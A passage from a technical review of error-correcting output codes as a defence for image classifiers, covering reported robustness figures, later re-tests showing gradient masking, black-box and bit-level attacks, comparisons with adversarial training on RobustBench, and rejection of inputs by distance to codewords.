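| 16-bit code, one network | 42.1% | 9.9% |
| Logistic decoder, one-hot labels, separate networks | 38.2% | 10.0% |
| 16-bit code, separate networks | 92.9% | 51.5% |
| 32-bit code, separate networks | 89.8% | 57.4% |
| 64-bit code, separate networks | not tested | 60.1% |
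| Adversarial training, one network | 92.5% | 47.0% |

Changing only the decoder made almost no difference, as expected, since it doesn't change the ranking of the classes. On MNIST, the code and the separate networks each helped alone, and together they helped far more. On CIFAR-10, neither helped much without the other. Gupta and Amin later found the same pattern with a different codebook.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the one-hot labels were split between two networks and the 16-bit code among four. On CIFAR-10, the four networks also had about three times as many weights as the single network. Size is a less likely explanation on MNIST, where they had only about a fifth more weights.

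At the time, these results compared very well with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the 32-bit ensemble was ten points more accurate under attack and two points more accurate on unaltered images, with 2.6 million weights instead of 45.9 million. It also needed no adversarial examples during training, which avoids the computation of running an attack on every batch.

Verma and Swami argued that gradient masking, which hides useful gradients from an attack, did not explain their results, because the networks used standard layers and accuracy fell close to zero as the perturbation budget grew. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply at around ε = 0.5, which is enough to turn any image a uniform grey. But an attack that succeeds with a large budget can still miss adversarial examples at a small one, and stronger attacks later overturned the reported accuracy figures.

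### Training the bits together

Song, Kang and Tay (2021), in *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks*, also wanted bit classifiers that fail on different inputs, but they trained them jointly. They first chose a codebook with both its rows and its columns far apart. Hamming distance is a poor measure of separation between columns because it is largest for complementary columns, which define the same task with the labels swapped. An untargeted attack that fools one of the two bit classifiers will therefore tend to fool the other.

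Song and colleagues instead used the variation of information, which measures how much information is gained and lost when one split of the classes replaces another. It is zero for complementary columns. In the codebook for aeroplanes, birds, cats and dogs, column 1 groups aeroplanes with cats and column 2 groups birds with cats. Knowing a class's side in one split doesn't help predict its side in the other, so the variation of information is 2 bits, the maximum for two-way splits. For columns 1 and 4, which share some information, it is about 1.2 bits. Finding the best codebook by this combined standard is computationally hard, so they used simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse codebook to avoid getting stuck.

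The bit classifiers share most of one small network. They have the first eight of its nine main blocks and the final linear layer in common, but each has its own ninth block. They share the final layer because, with separate ones, two bit classifiers could learn the same features in a different order, and an attack on one would then carry over to the other.

Song and colleagues also added a diversity term to the loss. In its original form, the term takes the features computed for one bit, passes them through another bit's final layer, and rewards an uncertain answer. This should discourage features that are useful for several bits. But when all the bits share a final layer, the swap has no effect, and the term only rewards each bit classifier for giving less certain answers. As Song and colleagues point out, this amounts to label smoothing, a common technique that trains a network towards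 targets slightly short of certainty. Removing the term from a 10-bit model reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD from 41.2% to 17.0%. The drop shows that the term matters, but it does not establish that diversity is the reason.

Their main 30-bit model was 88.4% accurate on MNIST under PGD attack with a perturbation budget of 0.3, compared with 79.2% in their test of Verma and Swami's 16-bit ensemble. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.04 (about 10/255), the figures were 71.6% and 63.1%. The 30-bit model for CIFAR-10 had about a fifth as many weights as the ensemble and was slightly less accurate on unaltered images, at 85.1% compared with 87.5%.

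The 16-bit ensemble's MNIST result is well below the 92.9% that Verma and Swami reported at the same budget. A likely cause is that Song and colleagues changed the attack, replacing the loss that PGD maximizes with one that avoids numerically unstable logarithms.

Their CIFAR-10 figures also contradict each other. The 30-bit model scored 71.6% against an attack with a budget of 0.04, but only 59.6% in a separate test with the smaller budget of 0.03. An attacker with a budget of 0.04 can use every change that a budget of 0.03 allows, so accuracy at 0.04 should be no higher than 59.6%. The attack that produced 71.6% must have missed many adversarial examples.

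In the test at 0.03, adversarial training alone reached 51.9% accuracy, and adding it to the 30-bit model raised that model's accuracy from 59.6% to 69.4%. If these figures were reliable, the code would add to the benefit of adversarial training.

Song and colleagues also tried giving every bit its own complete network. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 0.04 fell from 71.6% to 51.1%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell to 79.2%. They blame overfitting, since the separate networks had 8.2 million weights in total instead of 0.5 million. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that separation itself makes the bits robust.

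Spreading out the codebook's rows and columns does little if the bits still depend on the same features. In *Contrastive ECOC* (Chou and Chen, 2025), a single network learns its own codebook, with loss terms that push codewords apart and discourage correlated columns. After a one-step gradient attack, the paper's three versions classified 22% to 41% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 4.6% for an ordinary network. Under PGD, their accuracy was only 2.4% to 14.5%, compared with 0%. The version most robust to PGD was also about six percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the other two.

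### Random errors and chosen errors

Codes work best against errors that occur at random. Verma and Swami concede in a footnote that noise in coding theory is random and adversarial changes are not, but argue that the analogy is still useful.

If each bit is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the 16-bit code has more than three wrong bits 6.8% of the time, and correction is then no longer guaranteed. The 32-bit code, whose minimum distance between codewords is d = 16, exceeds its limit of seven wrong bits 1.2% of the time. The 64-bit code, with d = 32, exceeds its limit of 15 about 0.04% of the time. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, the ensembles with these three codes misclassified 48.5%, 42.6% and 39.9% of the images. Doubling the length of the code helped, but far less than it would against independent errors.

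The exponential bound that Kumoi and colleagues proved for independent noise depends on the noise in different bits partly cancelling out. When the decoder compares the scores of two classes, only the d bits in which their codewords differ matter. The right class's lead grows roughly in proportion to d, while the noise typically grows only in proportion to √d.

This cancellation fails when the errors have a common cause. Kumoi and colleagues define an effective distance, which accounts for correlation between errors in different bits. In one of their examples, the noise in each bit has a total variance of 1. If all the noise is independent, codebooks with distances of 6, 12 and 24 have effective distances equal to those values. If part of the noise is specific to each class and shared by every bit involving that class, the effective distances are only 5, 6.7 and 8, and no codebook can raise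 them above 10. These correlated errors arise without an attacker, but an attacker can look for changes that push all d bits in the same harmful direction, so that the damage grows as fast as the lead does.

Zhang and colleagues tested a favourable case by adding random Gaussian noise to the weights of trained classifiers. Accuracy under the heavier noise kept rising as codes got longer, even after accuracy without noise had levelled off. On MNIST with the heaviest noise, the shortest code did worse than one-hot labels, but longer codes did better. At the longer lengths tested, the codes beat one-hot labels on all four image datasets.

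Geometry helps explain this result. When noise moves the outputs in a random direction, only a small part of the movement is towards any particular decoding boundary. With 64 outputs, that part is typically about an eighth of the distance moved. But an attacker can direct all of the movement towards the boundary if some change to the image moves the outputs that way.

*SANAI* (2026) measures how much an attacker gains by choosing where errors fall. It protects a network's stored weights with an error-correcting code that can repair up to four bits per codeword when an attacker flips bits in memory. When neighbouring bits belonged to the same codeword, 500 chosen flips pushed 29 codewords past that limit, and one codeword received 27 flips. *SANAI* therefore uses a secret key to scatter the weights among codewords, so the attacker cannot tell which flips will fall in the same one. A white-box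 attacker faces no such secret in an output code, because they know the codebook and can compute the gradient of every bit.

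## How much robustness is left under stronger attacks

Verma and Swami's accuracy figures depended on a flaw in their test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen published defences, including this output code, and found all of them much weaker than originally reported. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, their attack reduced the code's accuracy from the reported 57% to less than 5%.

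### How rounding hid the gradient

PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so it can fail when the computer computes that gradient incorrectly. In Verma and Swami's program, the output for each bit went through a squashing function such as tanh, then a logarithm, then softmax, and then the second logarithm that cross-entropy requires. This chain has a usable gradient in exact arithmetic, but a computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, and the resulting rounding errors can destroy the gradient.

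Suppose the raw output for one bit is 10. Its tanh is about 0.999999996, which rounds to 1 in the 32-bit numbers common in neural networks. The slope of tanh, 1 − tanh², is then computed as exactly zero. According to this gradient, changing the image has no effect on the bit, so PGD doesn't alter the image to flip it, even if a small change would be enough. Logarithms also cause numerical problems near zero, where they tend to minus infinity.

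This is gradient masking. It is easy to overlook because, on ordinary images, the decoder returns the same class whether the value is stored as 0.999999996 or rounded to 1.

Tramèr and colleagues calculated the gradient without the unstable steps. This changes how the attack searches, but the altered images still have to fool the complete classifier. Accuracy fell below 20%, and a more persistent search brought it below 5%.

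### Two readings of one curve

Verma and Swami ruled out gradient masking because their curve of accuracy against the perturbation budget fell towards zero. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same curve, because accuracy was still nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5.

An attack with a budget of 0.5 can turn every image the same grey. The classifier then gives the same answer for every image, which is right for only 10% of them if the ten classes are equally common. An attack that leaves 40% accuracy at this budget has therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 30% of the images. It has probably missed others at smaller budgets, where they are harder to find.

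Verma and Swami relied on accuracy falling as the attack budget grew, but even a poor attack does more damage with a larger budget. Accuracy at a budget of 0.5 is a better test of the attack, because the highest possible accuracy at that budget is known in advance.

Two other defences among the thirteen resemble parts of the output code. One gave each class a fixed, well-separated point in the network's feature space and returned the class with the nearest point, much as soft decoding does with codewords. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the distances to those points directly, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 0.5% at the same budget of 0.031. The other was an ensemble trained with a diversity term that rewarded its members for disagreeing about the wrong classes. Its reported accuracy was 48% at a smaller budget of 0.01, and their attack reduced this to zero.

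Nearly all thirteen papers included some kind of adaptive attack. Many reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without working out what kind of attack the new defence required.

### Aiming at the bits

An attack can also fail because it was designed for a different kind of output. Verma and Swami tried Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image with one-hot labels but on only 29% with their output code. *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes* (Zhang, Tondi and colleagues, 2020) traced part of this difference to the attack. It normally works on the logits, which are the class scores when labels are one-hot. With an output code, the class scores come from the decoder and respond less to changes in the image than the raw bit outputs do.

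Zhang and colleagues therefore designed an attack that works on the bit outputs. They gave each bit its own network, where Verma and Swami had used one for every four bits, and they used targeted attacks, which are harder to carry out. Both choices favoured the defence. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded at the most thorough setting.

| Classifier and attack | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | MNIST |
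|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels, Carlini and Wagner's attack | 100% | 81.5% | 78% |
| Output code, Carlini and Wagner's attack | 92.6% | 42.3% | 57.6% |
| Output code, attack on the bit outputs | 98.6% | 93.3% | 72.3% |

The traffic-sign results show how much a robustness figure can depend on the attack. Carlini and Wagner's attack at the quickest setting fooled the output-code classifier only 7% of the time. The attack on the bit outputs at the most thorough setting fooled the same classifier 93.3% of the time.

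Using separate networks made the bits more independent. Zhang and colleagues saw single bits change during an attack while the others barely moved. The attack therefore had to work on the bits individually, but it still found perturbations that moved enough of them to change the classification.

The attacks behind these success rates had no fixed perturbation budget, so the rates cannot be compared with an accuracy at ε = 0.031. Zhang and colleagues instead measured the size of the changes with a signal-to-noise measure. On CIFAR-10, their average corresponds to an ℓ2 norm of about 0.67 for the output code and 0.55 for one-hot labels, so the attacker had to change the images by about a fifth more against the code. The increase was about 40% on MNIST and about 50% on traffic signs, although in each case the two attacks succeeded on different shares of the images. Zhang and colleagues called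 the gain in security minor.

### Attacks without the defence's gradient

Gradient masking offers little protection against an attacker who never uses the defended network's gradient. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tests nine defences, including Verma and Swami's output code, against such an attacker. The attacker trains a substitute network on some of the defence's training images, labelled by the defended classifier. The attack works if adversarial examples that fool the substitute also fool the defended classifier.

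Mahmood and colleagues gave the attacker 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 1% of the training images, and compared each defence with an undefended network under the same attack. On CIFAR-10, the output code was less accurate than the undefended network at every level except 1%. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale clothing images, it was 6.82 percentage points more accurate on average. They wanted a gain of at least 25 points in cases where the undefended network keeps about 40% accuracy.

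On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples made for an ordinary substitute network fooled the output code at least as well as they fooled an undefended classifier, except when the attacker had almost no data. This result also counts against the idea that giving bit classifiers different tasks makes them hard to fool at the same time.

Only two of the nine defences gained more than 25 points on CIFAR-10 against the attacker with all the training images, and both can reject an input instead of classifying it. A rejection also leaves the attacker without a class label for training the substitute model. The more robust of the two lost 17 points of accuracy on unaltered images.

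### What independent networks keep

Tramèr and colleagues concluded only that the published tests did not support the claims, not that output codes are worthless. Philippon and Gagné suspected that the weakness lay in the layers that Verma and Swami's bit classifiers shared, so they then examined whether a different architecture would do better.

Philippon and Gagné's bit classifiers have 11 convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, and a final layer that outputs one bit. In one design, every bit classifier is a separate network. In the others, groups of two or four share the first nine layers. They attacked each design with several versions of PGD, some of which bypassed the tanh function or used a more stable loss. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under the strongest of these attacks for each design, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 and no adversarial training.

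| Bit classifiers | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of four share layers | 1.4% | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| Pairs share layers | 7.1% | 11.7% | 12.0% |
| Fully independent | 26.4% | 25.0% | 23.6% |

The results for the designs with groups of four, which resemble Verma and Swami's, agree with the earlier re-test's figure of less than 5%. With full independence, the 16-bit code had 26.4% accuracy under attack and 85.8% on unaltered images. An ordinary ensemble of 16 networks kept almost no accuracy under attack, so the number of networks does not explain the difference. Gupta and Amin's separate networks had kept 16.48% accuracy at nearly the same attack budget.

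On Fashion-MNIST the code had a smaller advantage. With a budget of 0.06, the 16-bit independent design kept 29.0%, compared with 10.5% for the ordinary ensemble of 16.

The 26.4% accuracy probably still overstates the design's robustness. Under plain PGD, which tests only the last image it produces, the same design scored 41.1%. Accuracy fell to 26.4% when the attack also counted successful images from earlier steps. A search that steadily raises the loss should rarely return to a correctly classified image after finding a misclassified one, so the gap of almost 15 points suggests that the search was erratic.

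Philippon and Gagné argue that gradient masking had little effect, because accuracy fell to about zero at a budget of 0.08. This check is much stricter than Verma and Swami's, but the attacks could still have missed adversarial examples at 0.031. They also ran no black-box attacks and reported accuracy separately for each attack. The classifier may get an image right under one attack and wrong under another, so its accuracy against all the attacks together would be at most 26.4%.

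The perturbation budget can account for much of the difference between 26.4% and the 98.6% success rate that Zhang and colleagues found for codes with one network per bit. Philippon and Gagné also used Carlini and Wagner's attack, but they discarded any change with an ℓ2 norm above 1.0 and measured an accuracy of 27.0%. If typical changes have a norm of about 0.67, some images will need a change larger than 1.0. Those images count as successes for an attack with no budget but as failures for one with a budget of 1.0.

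### Why longer codes did not help

Longer codes can correct more errors, but with fully independent networks, lengthening the code left accuracy about the same under the ℓ∞ attacks and lowered it from 27.0% to 20.9% and then 16.3% under the ℓ2 attack.

In all three codebooks, the minimum distance d is half the number of bits, so the attacker must flip at least a quarter of the bits. A longer code therefore helps only if flipping the same share of the bits becomes harder as the number of bits grows. That happens if the bit errors are independent, but not if a change to the image tends to flip a fixed share of the bits.

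Philippon and Gagné counted the wrong bits in the output for each attacked image and plotted the distribution. When bit classifiers shared layers, the most common count was d, the minimum distance between codewords. Nearest-codeword decoding can already fail at d/2 wrong bits, so these attacks often pushed the output well past the point where errors become possible. An output with d wrong bits can exactly match the codeword of another class.

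With independent networks, the distribution of the number of wrong bits shifted towards the minimum that can cause a mistake. It was flattest for the 16-bit code, with a small peak near four wrong bits and no peak at eight. The attack still succeeded on most images, but it could not flip the bits together.

Philippon and Gagné attribute the short code's advantage to how much its columns differ. In the 16-bit codebook, any two columns differ for at least three of the ten classes, even after one column is inverted. In the 32-bit codebook, the minimum is two classes, or one after inversion. In the 64-bit codebook, it is one class either way. Two of the 64-bit code's bit classifiers may therefore learn splits that differ only in where they put one class, such as dogs, so they are likely to fail together.

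No 64-bit codebook for ten classes could meet the 16-bit standard, because its 64 columns and their inverted copies would have to form 128 strings of ten bits, each differing from all the others in at least three places. By Hamming's argument, balls of radius 1 around these strings could not overlap. Each ball contains a string and its ten neighbours, so the 128 balls would need 1,408 different strings, but only 1,024 strings of ten bits exist. With few classes, adding bits must eventually produce tasks that are nearly the same.

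This explanation fits the distributions, but Philippon and Gagné did not test it separately, for example by using a 16-bit codebook with deliberately similar columns. Their tests used 2,000 images, so differences of one or two points between code lengths may be due to chance.

### Adversarial training for each bit

Song and colleagues combined an output code with adversarial training by attacking the whole system and training every bit classifier on the same altered images. Philippon and Gagné objected that an attack on a 16-bit code can succeed by flipping as few as four bits. In that case, the other 12 classifiers train on images that were not designed to fool them, which does little to correct their weaknesses.

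They instead attacked each bit classifier separately and trained it on the resulting images. The table compares the two methods for the 16-bit code with independent networks. The number of steps refers to the PGD steps used to create each training image, and the last column gives accuracy under the version of PGD that had reduced the original code's accuracy to 26.4%.

| Target of the training attack | Steps | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
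|---|---|---|---|
| Each bit separately | 2 | 80.7% | 41.6% |
| Each bit separately | 5 | 75.2% | 44.2% |
| Whole system | 2 | 80.5% | 34.2% |
| Whole system | 5 | 78.2% | 36.4% |
| Whole system | 10 | 77.5% | 34.8% |

With two steps, training each bit separately raised accuracy under attack by 15.2 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 5.1 points. Five steps added another 2.6 points under attack but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 5.5 points. More steps made little difference for attacks on the whole system, which supports the explanation that most of the bit classifiers were training on the wrong images.

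The comparison does not show that the code adds anything to adversarial training, because Philippon and Gagné did not adversarially train an ordinary network or ensemble of the same design. That baseline matters because Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. This happened when the defence kept the training attack from finding good adversarial examples. Song and colleagues did include such a baseline, but contradictions in their PGD results make the comparison unreliable.

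### Learning the codebook

Most of these codebooks are fixed before training, and those designed without knowledge of the images may split the classes in ways that are needlessly hard to learn. In *Contrastive ECOC*, Chou and Chen have the network learn the codebook from the data instead.

Training begins without class labels, using an existing method called SimCLR. The program makes two randomly altered versions of each picture and trains the network to give them similar outputs, and to give dissimilar outputs for different pictures. Chou and Chen add a layer that produces one number for each position in the codeword, and a loss term that discourages different positions from varying together. After this stage, the program runs labelled pictures through the network and uses the average output for each class as that class's codeword, so the codewords consist of real numbers instead of bits.

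The network then trains with labels, using further loss terms that pull the output for each picture towards the outputs for other pictures of the same class and away from the codewords of other classes. The decoder computes the cosine similarity between the output and every codeword, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if in opposite directions, and then applies softmax.

Chou and Chen tested three versions of this method. The first and simplest keeps the codebook from the first stage. The second recalculates the codebook for every batch of images and penalises the two most similar codewords. The third takes the finished codebook from the second version and trains a network on it from scratch.

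The loss term for columns adds up the cosine similarities between all pairs of columns, so it rewards opposite columns even more than unrelated ones. If half the columns were identical and the rest were their complements, the total would be as low as possible, yet every column would split the classes in the same way. The other loss terms work against such an extreme codebook, but the column term does not measure what Dietterich and Bakiri meant by separate columns.

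Chou and Chen tested robustness with two standard attacks, PGD and a one-step gradient attack, but give neither the perturbation budget nor the number of PGD steps. They did not use AutoAttack, black-box attacks or attacks adapted to their decoder, any of which could reveal gradient masking. The best CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD, 14.5%, is therefore only an upper limit on robust accuracy at an unknown budget.

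Part of the improvement also comes from SimCLR. SimCLR training with ordinary labels raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 4.6% to 20.0%, close to the 21.9% reached by the version that did best under PGD. On traffic signs, that best version kept 13.0% accuracy under PGD, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary network, but its accuracy on unaltered images was only 57.9%, compared with the ordinary network's 92%. The results don't show whether learning the codebook helped, because they include no hand-designed or random codebooks, although the paper claims an advantage over both.

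### The present standard of adversarial training

The results for output codes can be compared with those on RobustBench, which allows changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.0314. The tests of output codes used a slightly smaller limit of 0.031, which makes little difference to the comparison.

As of April 2026, the top model on RobustBench was a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues, trained with 300 million additional images from a generative model. It correctly classifies 93.68% of unaltered images and 73.71% of attacked images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks it first. The model that Bunzel names as the most robust, with 75.28% accuracy on attacked images, ranks second because an attack adapted to its design reduces its accuracy to 73.10%. Even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness when a defence changes how gradients pass through the network.

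Newer models have reached similar robustness in other ways. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) builds on a 2025 method that had 71.31% accuracy under AutoAttack and 94.35% on unaltered images. That method uses 50 million images from a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. Huang, Chen and Lin also trained the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal features, which raised accuracy to 72.03% under attack and 95.13% on unaltered images.

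Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, added random noise to each image and then smoothed it with a filter that preserves edges. With adversarial training, their model reached 74.32% accuracy under standard AutoAttack, higher than the top entry on RobustBench. Random noise makes individual gradients unreliable, and accuracy fell to 73.00% when the attack averaged the gradient over many random draws. Stalder and colleagues suspect that gradient masking in the filter explains some of the gain at larger attack budgets, although some improvement remained under an attack that bypassed the filter. RobustBench excludes defences that rely on randomness when classifying, because adaptive attacks have often broken them.

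The table sets these models beside the 16-bit code with independent networks.

| Model | ℓ∞ budget | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit code | 0.031 | 85.8% | 26.4% |
| 16-bit code, adversarial training for each bit, two steps | 0.031 | 80.7% | 41.6% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method, on RobustBench | 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Top model on RobustBench, 2024 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
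| Training with diffusion features, 2026 | 8/255 | 95.13% | 72.03% |
| Noise and filter, 2026, gradient averaged over the noise | 8/255 | 90.12% | 73.00% |

The attacks differ too. The codes were tested against several versions of PGD, and the other models against AutoAttack, which is usually harder to withstand. The gap is also wide at small budgets. At 2/255, the model by Huang and colleagues kept 91.74%, while Gupta and Amin's optimised code, without adversarial training, kept 24.04% under PGD.

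Much of this gap reflects larger networks and far more training data. A fairer comparison is with a single ResNet-18, a relatively small standard network. The best ResNet-18 on RobustBench trained without additional images is 85.71% accurate on unaltered images and 52.48% accurate under AutoAttack. Its accuracy is about 11 points higher under attack than that of the adversarially trained code with two steps, and 5 points higher on unaltered images.

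## What nearest-codeword decoding assumes about every input

Nearest-codeword decoding assumes that every input belongs to one of the classes in the codebook. It returns the class with the closest codeword, however far away that codeword is, and cannot reject an input. The accuracy figures for output codes all come from images that meet this assumption. Even if an attacker has altered one of these images, it still has a correct class for the decoder to return.

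### Every string gets a class

In the seven-bit codebook for aeroplanes, birds, cats and dogs, the bit classifiers can produce 128 strings, and nearest-codeword decoding with a tie-break labels all of them. A decoder with a correction radius of 1 would accept only the four codewords and the 28 strings that differ from a codeword in one bit, and would reject the other 96.

| Distance to the nearest codeword | Strings | Of these, tied between classes |
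|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 28 | 0 |
| 2 | 52 | 28 |
| 3 | 36 | 32 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |

Of the 128 strings, 68 have more than one nearest codeword. For example, 0000000 is four bits away from every codeword, and the decoder returns "aeroplane" only because that class comes first.

Fentham, Parker and Ryan (2023), in *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*, give a formula for how often a decoder with correction radius t would accept a completely random string. For M classes and n bits, the probability is

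M · (C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,t)) / 2ⁿ

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n bits. In the seven-bit example, this is 3% if the decoder accepts only exact codewords and 25% if it corrects one bit. For ten classes and a 16-bit code with minimum distance d = 8, it rises from 0.015% with no correction to 10.6% when the decoder corrects three bits. With 32 bits and d = 16, it is still only about 1% when the decoder corrects seven bits. Nearest-codeword decoding accepts every string, whatever the length of the code.

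Fentham and colleagues therefore advise against correcting more bits than the task needs. The formula is only a rough guide, because a network's outputs for an image of noise are not random bits. The group's own decoders accepted noise much more often than the formula predicts.

### Inputs that belong to no class

A slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so if the alteration makes one bit wrong, correction recovers the right answer. But if a program that reads digits is given a photograph of a shirt or an image of random pixels, no row of the codebook is right, and any class the decoder returns is an error. In Hamming's terms, nobody sent a codeword, so there is no original message to recover.

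A longer code or more accurate bit classifiers cannot fix this. The first bit classifier in the seven-bit example separates aeroplanes and cats from birds and dogs. A shirt belongs to neither group, so neither 0 nor 1 is correct for it.

The closed-set assumption is that every input belongs to one of the classes the model was trained on. Softmax classifiers make it too, because their probabilities always add up to one over the known classes. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) shows a picture of rocks that an ImageNet network labels as a baseball. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) describes a network that learned only the digits 0 to 5 and labels an 8 as a 3. In the network's internal features, this 8 is closer to the 2s than to the 3s.

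In some applications, unknown inputs are normal. A face-identification system compares each face with a gallery of enrolled people. *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* (Günther, Cruz and colleagues, 2017) points out that only a fraction of the faces a real system processes are enrolled, so the system has to reject the rest.

Unlike softmax, an output code gives a measurable distance from the nearest legitimate output. The string 0000000, for example, is not a codeword, whereas softmax turns any set of logits into a valid list of probabilities. Ordinary decoding uses the distances to choose a class and then discards them.

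### Low confidence as a substitute for rejection

A designer could keep the ordinary decoder and reject any input whose highest class probability is low. Verma and Swami tested their classifiers on images made entirely of random pixels. The table gives the share of these images for which the highest class probability was below 0.9, so a higher share is better.

| Design | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
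| Softmax, one-hot labels, one network | 27.0% | 40.4% |
| Logistic decoder, one-hot labels, one network | 68.4% | 49.2% |
| 16-bit code, one network | 67.3% | 70.0% |
| Logistic decoder, one-hot labels, separate networks | 90.5% | 49.5% |
| 16-bit code, separate networks | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Adversarial training, one network | 35.1% | 98.1% |

The 16-bit ensemble rarely classified noise with high confidence. On MNIST, though, most of the improvement came from the logistic decoder and the separate networks rather than the code. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network with ordinary softmax did almost as well as the ensemble.

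Random pixels are also an easy test, because nobody chose them to produce a confident answer. The correlation formula that turns the bit outputs into probabilities does not measure how far the output is from a codeword. Suppose every output in the seven-bit example is exactly −1 or 1, with −1 written as 0. The string 1011000 differs from the aeroplane codeword in three bits and from each of the others in five, so its correlation is 1 with aeroplane and −3 with every other class. Negative correlations count as zero, so aeroplane gets a probability of 1, the same as if the output had matched its codeword exactly.

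A string with one wrong bit never gets more than 0.83, because at least one other class also has a positive correlation. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore reject all 28 of these strings, but it would accept 28 strings that are two or three bits from the nearest codeword.

The formula also ignores the overall strength of the outputs. If all seven match the aeroplane codeword with a strength of only 0.01, aeroplane still gets a probability of 1, even though every bit classifier is almost undecided.

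The formula is undefined when no class has a positive correlation. With Verma and Swami's Hadamard codewords, this happens at the opposite of any codeword and at the six rows of the 16-row matrix that their CIFAR-10 codebook leaves out. A slight shift from one of these points towards a codeword can leave a single tiny positive correlation, which the division turns into a probability of 1.

The confidence measure that Dietterich and Bakiri used, the gap between the nearest and second-nearest codewords, has a similar limitation. The gap is 2 for 1011000, the same as for a string with only one wrong bit. The gap measures how clearly one class beats the others, which is useful when one of them must be right, as was the case for every input in their tests. On a dataset of spoken letters, for example, they could set aside the least confident cases and classify more than half of the test examples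 without a mistake.

Later work added rejection to output codes. *A Framework for Multiclass Reject in ECOC Classification Systems* (Marrocco, Simeone and Tortorella, 2007) proposed two rules, one that estimates the reliability of the final output and one that estimates that of each bit classifier. *Design of reject rules for ECOC classification systems* (Simeone, Marrocco and Tortorella, 2012) called these the external and internal approaches. The external approach leaves the system unchanged, while the internal one needs a slightly different decoder.

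Rejecting individual bits can make decoding easier, because a missing bit does less harm than a wrong one. In the seven-bit example, any two codewords differ in four places, so they still differ in at least one when three bits are missing, and the remaining four identify the class if they are correct. But an input from an unknown class may still produce seven bits that all look reliable. *Learning and the Unknown*, a 2019 survey, makes the same point about rejection in general, that how uncertain an input looks does not show whether it is unknown.

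### Attacks that produce high confidence

Low confidence is an even less reliable warning when an attacker knows about the threshold. Zhang and colleagues added a confidence margin to their attack on the bit outputs. With a margin of zero, attacked CIFAR-10 images received an average probability of 0.546 for the wrong class, well below the 0.908 that clean images received for their true class. A threshold could have caught many of the attacked images.

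When Zhang and colleagues raised the margin to 5, the average probability of the wrong class rose to 0.993, and that of the true class fell from 0.194 to about 0.001. The classifier was now more confident on the altered images than on the clean ones, and no threshold on the highest probability could separate them. The attack's success rate fell only from 88.0% to 82.7%, partly because Zhang and colleagues no longer counted images that missed the margin as successes. The average ℓ2 norm of the change to an image grew by a little over 40%, from about 0.66 to about 0.94.

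With Carlini and Wagner's attack, the average probability of the wrong class also rose, from 0.328 to 0.914, but the attack's success rate fell further, from 62.3% to 42.3%.

Measuring the distance to the codeword would not have stopped the stronger attack either. A margin of 5 requires every bit output to match the target codeword with a strength of about 0.99 or more. The output string is then exactly the codeword of the wrong class, so even a decoder that accepted only exact codewords would have accepted it.

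### Keeping the distance

Distance to the nearest codeword can still reveal attacks that don't aim for a codeword. In *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations*, Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026) observe that earlier work with Hadamard codes had not used the codes' redundancy for detection. Their decoder separates uncertainty between classes from inconsistency among the bits.

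An output is consistent if it is a weighted average of codewords, and inconsistent otherwise. If a network gives aeroplane and bird a probability of ½ each, the consistent output is the average of their codewords. In the seven-bit example, with each output read as the probability that the bit is 1, that average is ½, ½, 1, 0, ½, ½, 1. Only the bits in which the two codewords differ are uncertain.

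For Hadamard codewords, the decoder divides the correlation with each class by the number of bits. This gives a list P̃, which may contain negative numbers or fail to add up to one. The decoder then finds the closest valid list of probabilities, P*, and keeps the difference as an error vector:

e = P* − P̃

An exact codeword gives an error of zero. The correlation formula is undefined for the opposite of a codeword in a ten-class codebook, but this decoder gives each of the other nine classes a probability of 1/9, with a large error. If all the bits match a codeword with a strength of only 0.01, the decoder gives the matching class a probability of about 0.11, and the error is again large.

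Görnhardt and colleagues tested the error vector on networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They used the size of the error, averaged over all pixels, to tell altered images from clean ones. The alterations included three attacks and two kinds of random noise. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen altered image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 50%.

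| Output and score | Result |
|---|---|
| One-hot with softmax, uncertainty of the probabilities | 72.5% |
| One-hot without softmax, error vector | 76.9% |
| Hadamard code, error vector | 80.4% |

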